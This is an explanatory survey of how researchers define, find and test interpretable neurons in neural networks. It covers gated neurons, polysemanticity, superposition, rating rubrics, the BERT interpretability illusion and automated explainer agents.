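# What Counts as an Interpretable Neuron: Stating, Testing and Failing to Find an Explanation

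## Neurons, firings and what there is to explain

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small, similar steps. The smallest step researchers usually study is the neuron, which takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number, its activation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, until the whole network performs well. Any role a neuron takes on is a by-product of this process, and interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. They call a neuron interpretable when they can explain its firing (the occasions when its activation moves far from its resting value) by a property a person can describe, such as snow in a photograph or Korean text.

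Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its variables, except that the variables have no names. An instruction that adds five to *x* means little to a reader who doesn't know what *x* stands for. On this view, finding out what the neurons stand for is close to the central task, because every weight connects one activation to another.

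### What a neuron computes

A simple neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The textbook choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example with incoming values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero.

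In a convolutional vision network, a neuron applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image and outputs a map with a value for each position. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, but Feucht and Bau use "neuron" for the whole filter. Such a neuron fires on snow if its map has high values where the snow is. The highest value on the map gives one number per image.

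Language models need a little more set-up. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer of the model adds something to that list. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The neurons discussed in the language-model literature are the hidden units of the MLP. If x is the list of numbers that the MLP receives, a plain neuron computes

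a = ReLU(w_in · x)

and adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Here w_in and w_out are two lists of weights, fixed once training ends, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The context decides how large a is. It has no influence on w_out, so a neuron can only ever add more or less of the same thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a steering vector being a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's residual stream to push its behaviour in some direction.

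Olah's reason to expect a single neuron to stand for something is that the nonlinearity treats each neuron separately, which makes it useful for the network to line up a property of the input with one neuron rather than with an arbitrary mixture of several. Researchers call a set of coordinates with this advantage a privileged basis. The coordinates of the MLP's output, which the model gets by adding up all the w_out vectors, lack this advantage, and the difference shows in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that would reproduce the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Sets made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than sets made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had often used the output coordinates to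 represent "neurons", which made neurons look worse than they are.

### Gated neurons fire in two directions

Few current language models use plain neurons. Most use a gated design, and the commonest version, according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, is SwiGLU, found in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of input weights and multiplies their results:

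a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

As before, the neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It is nearly equal to z for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z, and in between it dips below zero to a minimum of about −0.28. The first factor therefore works as a gate. The second factor doesn't pass through a nonlinearity, so it has no lower bound. When the gate is open and the second factor is well below zero, the neuron fires strongly in the negative direction, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

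Each of the two factors can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's firings into these four groups and demonstrates it on a neuron in the last layer of the open language model OLMo-7B. The neuron's w_out is close to the direction that makes the model more likely to produce the word "again". The table shows the paper's findings alongside a worked calculation in which the gate sum has size 3 and the other sum has size 2.

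| Gate sum | Other sum | Activation in the worked case | The "again" neuron in Gerstner and Schütze |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | +5.7 | no obvious pattern |
| positive | negative | −5.7 | 67.7% of cases; the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | positive | −0.28 | no obvious pattern |
| negative | negative | +0.28 | 17.3% of cases; in the strongest, "again" is often the right next word or a plausible one |

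The readable group is the one in which two negative values multiply to give a positive one, usually small. A researcher who collected only the largest positive activations would have seen the first row, where "door" and the end of "volcanoes" appear together, and would probably have given up on the neuron.

For most purposes, a coarser division of the neuron's activations into two poles, positive and negative, is enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show why the poles should be treated separately. When the gate is well open, the activation is roughly the product of the two sums. It is large and positive for inputs along w_gate + w_in, and large and negative for inputs along w_gate − w_in. These directions are close to perpendicular, so knowing what activates the positive pole helps very little in predicting what activates the negative one.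 Shabalin and Piotrowski count every gated neuron as two features, one per pole, with output w_out for the positive pole and −w_out for the negative.

Researchers still tend to study only neurons' large positive values, even though model architectures have changed. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) attributes this habit to the ReLU era and offers a reason to drop it. Zeroing only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small set of neurons sharply damaged the models' grammar, while doing the same to many more neurons outside that set left grammar largely intact.

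### Top examples

To get a first idea of a neuron, researchers usually run the network over a large collection of images or texts, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the inputs on which it fired most strongly, called its top examples. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts and kept the sixteen strongest cases in each sign combination. For vision networks, Dumitru Erhan proposed a method in 2009 that needs no collection of images. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step until the neuron's activation is as high as possible.

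Feucht and Bau retell an easy case from David Bau's doctoral work. The researchers studied VGG-16, a network trained to name the kind of scene in a photograph. For each neuron, they marked the parts of images where its activation was in its top one per cent, and compared those parts with a separate model's labels for the same regions. Some neurons matched aeroplanes, others matched heads or fur, and one matched snow. When the researchers set the snow neuron's activation to zero, the network's accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10%.

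However, a neuron that looks consistent in its top examples can look mixed at lower activations. The top sixteen examples out of 20 million tokens don't show the neuron's middling activations, which are far more numerous. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a judge could tell one neuron's examples from another's. The judge did well with the strongest examples, but the score fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activation.

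### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons seem to respond to a mix of things, even when we look only at the inputs that activate them most strongly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The most famous example is a vision neuron that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. The word "appears" is needed because, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out, the label can depend on what the observer counts as a single concept, and inputs that seem unrelated at first may turn out to share something.

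Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemanticity, in which a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of neuron activations. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. If most features are absent from most inputs, the slight overlaps between their directions rarely do harm. Some neurons in such a layer have to take part in several features, so they will look polysemantic.

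A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when the layer has as many neurons as features, though people often conclude from such a neuron that features outnumber neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two unrelated features. The first feature raises both neurons, and the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron then responds to both features, although a rotation of the axes would separate them perfectly.

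Bricken and colleagues show how training can favour a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss, even though no feature directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train language models whose neurons would each respond to a single feature because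 very few could be active at once, and they concluded from results of this kind that the approach could not work.

Superposition somewhere in a model does not make its neurons polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This expectation comes from reasoning, based partly on toy models, and not from measurements of large ones. It does show that neither idea implies the other, since polysemanticity is something an observer reports about a neuron and superposition is a theory about how the network stores things.

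### Why much of the field turned to learned units

If features lie along combinations of neurons, it makes sense to look for those combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find them. It rewrites a layer's list of activations x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises the use of many directions at once, so only a few f values are nonzero on any input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. The learned directions were easier to interpret than the neurons, and for several years much of the field explained them instead. However, the copy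 is imperfect, and Arora and colleagues note that what it leaves out ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. In 2026 several groups argued that the neurons had been understandable all along, most prominently Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

### What fires it, and what its firing does

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output vector, w_out, determines what the firing adds. An explanation of a neuron may concern either. To explain the input side, researchers look for what the inputs that make the neuron fire have in common, usually starting with top examples. To explain the output side, they look for what changes in the rest of the network because the neuron fired. They either read w_out, for instance by checking which next words it makes more likely, or use ablation, which means replacing the activation with zero or an average value and watching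 the result. Bricken and colleagues require both explanations for any unit that is to be useful for interpretation, and the two must be consistent.

The snow neuron's effect matches what it fires on. It fires on snow, and without it the network gets worse at recognizing ski resorts. The "again" neuron is harder to explain. Its output vector is easy to interpret, but in two thirds of cases its activation is negative, which makes "again" less likely, at places where the next word is usually "meanwhile" or a similar word. Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious connection between "again" and these places, though "again" may be a rival candidate for the next word there.

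Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. The neuron's output adds the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if we consider only the inputs it fires on. An automated description of when the neuron fires, of the kind that much past work relied on, does not mention John.

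## Choosing a standard for "interpretable"

The "John" neuron isn't interpretable if the inputs that activate it must share an obvious theme, but it easily qualifies if someone only needs to be able to describe its effect. Published figures for the share of interpretable neurons depend heavily on which standard is used.

### A property someone can put into words

A convenient starting point is the definition in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which requires that a neuron respond to an articulable property of the input. The paper later adds that the property must be coherent and that the neuron's activations must reliably correspond to it.

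Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to build language models in which more neurons would meet this definition. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest sums getting most of it. Multiplying each sum by its share turns 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The 4 in 4, 0, 0 and 0 stays almost unchanged, while four sums of 1 shrink to a quarter each. A property spread thinly across many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which favors giving it a neuron of its own during training.

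To find out whether this worked, Elhage and colleagues had to judge hundreds of neurons, and checking even one properly takes a long time. Cammarata and colleagues had needed two papers and seven lines of evidence to establish that a handful of vision neurons detect curves. Elhage and colleagues therefore asked only whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation "on quick investigation".

The raters were authors of the paper. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red marked the strength of each firing. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. If so, the neuron counted as interpretable. The neurons came in random order, and the raters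 didn't know which came from SoLU models and which from ordinary ones. They judged 60 neurons from each of ten models (an ordinary one and a SoLU one at each of five sizes) and 60 from a control model.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% for ordinary models and about 60% for SoLU models. In the largest pair, with 64 layers, it was 33% for the ordinary model and 42% for the SoLU model, or about 20 neurons against 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. One explanation Elhage and colleagues offer is that neurons in larger models stand for more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't work out in two minutes. But the ordinary model's share hardly fell at this size, so the explanation would also have to cover why only the SoLU neurons became harder to interpret.

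### What a quick look leaves out

The raters judged only strong firings, and ignoring weak ones is a particular concern with the SoLU models. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a step after it that rescales the layer's activations. This step also enlarges small activations, so it may let the network keep using properties that SoLU had squeezed into them. The raters saw the activations from before the rescaling, so some of the gain in interpretability may have come from moving the unreadable part of the layer into small activations that they didn't judge.

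The authors later added a caveat to the paper that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron that is consistent when it fires strongly would tend to be consistent in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models built to make the strong firings consistent.

Raters also saw few cases in which the proposed rule held but the neuron did not fire, because such cases appeared only if they happened to be in the same snippet as a firing. A neuron that fires on one mention of music in ten would look the same on this test as one that fires on every mention.

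Even with a written threshold of 80%, the raters applied different standards. One found about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40%. All three put the SoLU models at about 60%. When they discussed the results afterwards, the stricter rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. A change of rater could therefore roughly halve or double a figure such as "35% of neurons are interpretable".

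### Features that nobody understands yet

The SoLU paper's definition leaves open whether a neuron represents a feature if it responds reliably to something nobody can state. A few months later, much the same team considered three working definitions of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) and warned against settling on one too early. They mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It might rely on some chemical structure that people don't initially understand, which makes it a good test of all three definitions.

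The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This includes AlphaFold's unknown structure, but it also means that every neuron would represent a feature perfectly, because every neuron's activation is a function of the input. The cat-and-car neuron would be as good an example as the snow neuron. Elhage and colleagues object that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The features they have in mind also recur across different models.

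Another definition counts a property as a feature only if people can understand it. AlphaFold's structure would then become a feature when a chemist works out what it is, even though nothing in the network has changed. The definition also rules out features that people can't interpret, so it can't be used to ask whether a network has any.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. AlphaFold's structure could pass this test even if nobody understood it. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular, because it uses neurons to define the features that are supposed to explain neurons. It is also hard to apply, since nobody can be sure that a given network is large enough. In the SoLU models, a small model's neuron for hexadecimal text seemed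 to split in a larger model into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". If this splitting continues indefinitely, there is no final list of features.

Still, only the third definition gives a researcher a way to test a neuron that has no explanation yet. If neurons with the same firing pattern appear reliably in other, larger networks, this is evidence that the pattern is a feature, even before anyone can explain it.

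### The 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with features, their name for the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. To avoid relying on the strongest firings, they divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and took examples from each. One author then used a six-step procedure to score each interval separately, without knowing whether the unit was a neuron or a feature.

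| Step | Points | What the annotator did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Formed an interpretation from the examples at all levels and from the next tokens that the unit makes more likely |
| 2 | 0–3 | Rated their confidence in the interpretation |
| 3 | 0–5 | Rated how well the tokens with high activations fitted it |
| 4 | 0–3 | Rated how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fitted it |
| 5 | 0–1 | Gave a point if some of those tokens didn't fit, but the size of the effect clearly separated them from the ones that did |
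| 6 | 0–3 | Rated how specific the interpretation was |

The points add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14. A unit with full marks in step 4 has no tokens that fail to fit, so step 5 doesn't apply and adds no points. Step 5 is useful because overlapping features can leave faint, meaningless effects on unrelated tokens, and a unit shouldn't lose much for these if its main effects are clear. Step 6 guards against interpretations such as "fires on English text", which would fit almost any example.

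The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 units. Bricken and colleagues "very subjectively" considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median interval for the learned features scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it.

This zero is compatible with the 35% in the SoLU study, because if only about a third of neurons suggest a rule, the median neuron does not. The zero also comes from a single-layer model, so it is weak evidence about neurons in large models with gated layers.

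The rubric improves on the quick look by covering weaker firings and giving points for the unit's effects. However, it doesn't check whether the unit stays silent on inputs that fit its description, so a unit can get full marks without firing on most of them. The total also combines judgements about the unit with the annotator's confidence, which depends partly on the annotator.

### Four standards that often run together

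People who call a neuron interpretable may mean that someone can describe in words when it fires, or can predict whether it will fire on new inputs. They may also mean that the model uses what the neuron represents, or that the neuron matches a concept people already have.

One neuron in a one-layer SoLU model seems to meet all four standards. It fires on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. These strings often appear in web addresses. The description is short, and a person can recognise such strings at a glance. The neuron makes fragments of mixed-case letters more likely to come next and common English words less likely. Base64 is also a name programmers already know.

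Bricken and colleagues found a learned feature that can be described but is hard for a person to predict. It fired on some base64 strings and not others, with no obvious rule. One of its top tokens, "ICAgICAg", is base64 for six spaces, which was a clue that the feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Anyone can understand this description, but few people could apply it by eye, because encoded text looks as random as any other encoded data. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings with a program. A rater with two minutes and no such program would almost certainly have called the feature uninterpretable. Conversely, a person could learn from examples to predict a unit's firings without being able to say how.

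A unit can also be **easy to describe and predict even though the model doesn't use it**. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". In an automated test, a language model described each feature and then predicted its activations, and the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. But the descriptions were unrelated to the features' effects on the output, and the language model did no better than chance when it used them to predict which tokens a feature makes more likely. On the 14-point rubric, such a feature would get no points for its effects but could still score 11, well above the level Bricken and colleagues considered quite interpretable, so a single total can hide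 complete failure on one standard.

The "John" neuron from Shone and Dunlap has roughly the opposite problem. Its effect is easy to state, but the automated description of when it fires misses what matters about it.

What it takes for a model to use a property needs some care. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

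- **Information:** the activations vary with the property closely enough that someone could read the property off them.
- **Use:** removing this information from the activations makes the model worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** copying the activations from an input that has the property into one that lacks it makes the model more likely to treat the property as present.

The comparison with labelled regions showed that the snow neuron from the scene-recognition network meets the criterion of information, and the ablation showed that it meets the criterion of use. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher could give the neuron a high activation on a photograph of a beach and see whether the network became more likely to classify the scene as "ski resort". Looking at top examples can provide evidence only about information.

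**Familiarity** can be the least or the most demanding standard, depending on the case. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appears to fire on numbers used to count people and on no other numbers. It would fire on "three" in "three sisters" but not in "three chairs". English has no word for this category, although the rule is easy to state and apply. Japanese speakers might find it more natural, since their language has a special counting word for people. If researchers accepted only familiar concepts, whether this neuron is interpretable would depend on their first language.

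Familiar labels can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. One of Bricken and colleagues' learned features looks like another base64 detector, but it fires mainly on the letters in these strings, and a separate feature fires on the digits. Someone who labelled the first feature "base64" would wrongly predict that it fires on the digits too.

For a person explaining a neuron, familiarity is best treated as a convenience. It makes a description quicker to find and understand, but it isn't required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people lack but could learn with some effort from concepts that nobody could translate into human terms. Only the second kind would make a neuron permanently impossible to describe.

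### What counts as one thing

The raters in the SoLU study looked for a "single rule or category", and any phrase relating to music counted as one. This standard is harder to apply to a neuron that fires on the same idiom in two languages, because the verdict can depend on which languages the rater knows. Such a neuron might fire on the English "it's raining cats and dogs" and the French "il pleut des cordes" (literally "it's raining ropes"). A rater who knows no French would see pets in one set of examples and an unknown phrase in the other, and would mark the neuron as uninterpretable. A bilingual rater would see that both phrases describe heavy rain and could mark it as interpretable.

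Networks sometimes separate what a person might group together. Elhage and colleagues found three neurons that fire on the word "die", one for German, one for Dutch and one for Afrikaans. The word can mean "the" in both German and Afrikaans, yet the model has a separate neuron for each. A person who expected one neuron per meaning or one per spelling would be wrong here.

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity is too flexible to explain what holds a category together. It depends on which attributes count and how much weight each one gets, and these change with the context and the task. A cat and a car are very different if the question is what to feed them, and rather alike if it is what might be blocking the driveway. *Respects for Similarity*, a later psychology paper, quotes their conclusion that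 similarity is "at least as much a consequence as a cause" of a concept's coherence. They attributed much of that coherence to people's theories, meaning background knowledge about why certain attributes matter and how they are connected.

If this is right, checking whether a neuron's top examples look alike isn't enough to decide whether it detects one thing. There has to be a reason for grouping them, and the network's use of the neuron is a good place to look for one. If the idiom neuron makes words about umbrellas and floods more likely in both languages, heavy rain is a good reason to group its firings together. If it makes words about pets more likely in English and words about sailing more likely in French, it probably has two functions. For the "John" neuron, the reason is simply that the same name comes next. Tigges and colleagues use a related standard to count a neuron's "computational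 functions". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes each function as a context in which the neuron fires, joined to a reason for the firing.

Looking at how a feature is used does not settle how finely to divide features, however. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature with a dictionary of 512 entries, three with 4,096 and many more with 16,384. Features for the word "the" split in a similar way. A small dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. A larger dictionary had one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". These narrower features have different effects, so the divisions are not arbitrary. The broad feature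 isn't a mistake either, since all these uses of "the" make a technical noun more likely.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to push a model towards mathematical language may need no finer category than "the" in mathematical writing, while someone who wants to guarantee that the model will never do something may need every subdivision. Claims about how many things a neuron detects are therefore hard to compare unless researchers state the level of detail at which they counted.

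### Explanations that can turn out to be wrong

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a standard for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They say a valid explanation must be **model-level**, which means it concerns the network itself and not a larger product built around it. It must be **ontic**, referring to things that really exist inside the network. It must be **causal-mechanistic**, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. It must also be **falsifiable**, leading to predictions that a test could contradict.

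Most descriptions of single neurons don't meet this standard. "Fires on snow" describes a correlation, and a causal-mechanistic explanation would also have to trace how earlier neurons make the snow neuron fire and how its output affects the network's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still see value in work that doesn't meet their definition, and a description of when a neuron fires can be a useful part of a fuller explanation. But even a modest description can be falsifiable, and if it isn't, a researcher can't find out that it is wrong.

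We can try this on the cat-and-car neuron. Elhage and colleagues couldn't completely rule out a deep connection between its inputs, though they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated features. Cammarata has since argued that the field misread its best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and that most of the groupings that looked arbitrary were not. Suppose someone proposes that the neuron detects a pair of bright, symmetrical spots, which would cover both eyes and headlights. This is a single property, and the proposal is falsifiable because it predicts that the neuron will fire on owls but not on a cat seen from behind. However, Elhage and colleagues report that the neuron also fires on paws, which counts against the proposal.

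The proposer could now change the description to "paired bright spots, or paws". A companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, deals with repairs of this kind. Following the physicist David Deutsch, it recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to fit contrary evidence. The paper gives each explanation E a score,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

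where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. The original proposal fails this test if adding "or paws" improves the fit by more than it costs in complexity. The revised version may fail too, because replacing "paired bright spots" with "cat faces and car fronts" would stop it from predicting firings on owls, if the neuron turns out to ignore them.

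The remaining explanation is a list of cat faces, car fronts and paws, with the claim that the neuron fires on nothing else. Nobody would call this list a single concept, and the SoLU raters would have had to mark the neuron as uninterpretable unless one item covered 80% of its strongest firings. Yet the list is short, anyone can understand it, and a single strong firing on a teapot would count against it. "Something sleek about the shape" sounds more like a single concept, but it is a worse explanation if its supporters can stretch "sleek" to cover whatever the neuron fires on next.

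## Finding a hypothesis and stating it so that it can fail

A description of a neuron can fail only if it rules something out. A researcher who has seen only the neuron's strongest activations can't know what to rule out, so the choice of examples matters even before the researcher writes the description.

### Sampling firings and near-misses

A researcher can see more than the strongest firings by dividing the activations into bands and taking examples from each. The neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger does this by quantile, as Gerstner and Schütze note, with ranges such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. But a neuron is usually near its resting value on most tokens, so the lower quantiles contain hardly any firings. Bands of equal width, like the 11 that Bricken and colleagues used, yield more examples of moderate firings. Recording how many tokens fall in each band also helps,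 because without these counts nobody can tell whether an odd group of examples makes up one firing in ten or one in ten thousand.

The sample should also include near-misses, which are inputs that resemble the firing examples but do not make the neuron fire. Random inputs are a poor substitute. If a vision neuron fires on ski slopes and not on offices, it might be responding to snow, white surfaces or mountains. Testing it on a white beach and a green mountain would help separate these possibilities.

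Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own experiments) that tests every hypothesis by writing 12 texts on which the unit should fire and 12 matched controls on which it shouldn't. In one case, a description based only on top examples was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After a few rounds of testing, the best description was informal French phrasing in such discussions. A control such as an English post about a broken printer could expose this mistake, because it fits the first description but not the second.

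### Four groups of examples for a gated neuron

For a gated neuron, the researcher has to repeat this sampling for both poles, and preferably for all four combinations of signs. The "again" neuron shows why the weights alone can't reliably predict which combinations matter. Its two lists of input weights are very similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two sums to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive, but the signs usually differed. The readable firings, where both sums are negative, never rise above 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. Many of these small firings occur on the word "once", as in "once again".

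GLUScope shows how often each combination occurs and gives separate examples for four quantities: the gate sum, its value after Swish, the other sum and the final activation. A researcher can see whether a firing was strong because the gate's value was large or because the other sum was. Recording the activations of a whole model took about five days on one graphics processor, after which making a page for each additional neuron takes under a minute. However, GLUScope shows only the strongest examples for each combination, so it leaves out moderate firings. A researcher with little time should start with the combinations that occur often, even if their activations are small.

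### The BERT illusion

A sample can cover every band and every combination of signs and still mislead if all the text is of one kind. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of Google's language model BERT. They used sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, a question-answering benchmark built from Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and a collection of novels. For each neuron, they gathered the top examples from each dataset separately. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for one simple concept within any single dataset, but for three different concepts across the four.

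To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing where the sentences came from. The sets were top examples for 25 neurons and 33 random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), plus 29 random draws of sentences. Annotators found a pattern in about 80% of the top-example sets and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets, rather than the one expected from a stable meaning. Random directions looked about as meaningful as neurons.

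Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the top examples show what activates the neuron most within that slice. Second, BERT represents text as lists of numbers, which are points in an embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together there, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble each other. Third, annotators sometimes see a pattern in unrelated sentences.

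The tie between neurons and random directions is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because what Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the embedding space. Like the coordinates of an MLP's output, these have no nonlinearity of their own to distinguish them from other directions. A hidden unit of an MLP has one, so it might do better against random directions. Narrow datasets are a problem for any unit, though, and Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing hypotheses on several datasets.

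Later researchers have mostly responded by drawing text from more sources. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the same two sources. But if a neuron means one thing in chats and another on the web, the top examples from the combined text will come mainly from whichever source produces higher activations, and the description will miss the other meaning. It is safer to keep the samples separate, write a description from each and check whether the descriptions agree.

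Descriptions based on different datasets can disagree even when the neuron has only one function, because each may capture only part of it. The "John" neuron would look like a detector of password-cracking tools in a collection of programming forums and like a detector of Gospels in a collection of sermons.

### How automated explainers propose and revise

A person can follow this procedure for a few dozen neurons, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described both poles of every neuron for about five cents per neuron. They built on an earlier OpenAI method in which one language model explains a neuron and another uses the explanation to simulate its activations. Their explainer takes 10 to 20 top examples from one pole, with the firing tokens marked, and produces 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator then uses each description to predict activations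 on new text, consisting of 20 top examples and five random passages, and they keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. The random passages penalise broad descriptions, which would wrongly predict firings there.

Candidate explanations of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description that listed fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to spelling, which the explainer identified only because it generated several candidates.

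On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. But the expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer produced 25. Choi and colleagues had also trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions, and with an untrained simulator the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. More fundamentally, they acknowledge that the descriptions cover little besides the strongest firings. Five random passages are also unlikely to include near-misses. A neuron described as firing on reinforcement learning terms might fire on all of machine learning, and random web text would rarely reveal it.

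An agent can look for such cases itself. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that explains vision neurons. It gives GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, tools to retrieve a neuron's 15 top images, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's response. In an example from MIT, the agent proposed that a neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and tested each idea separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the activation. The original picture was an almost ideal near-miss because the face was the same in both.

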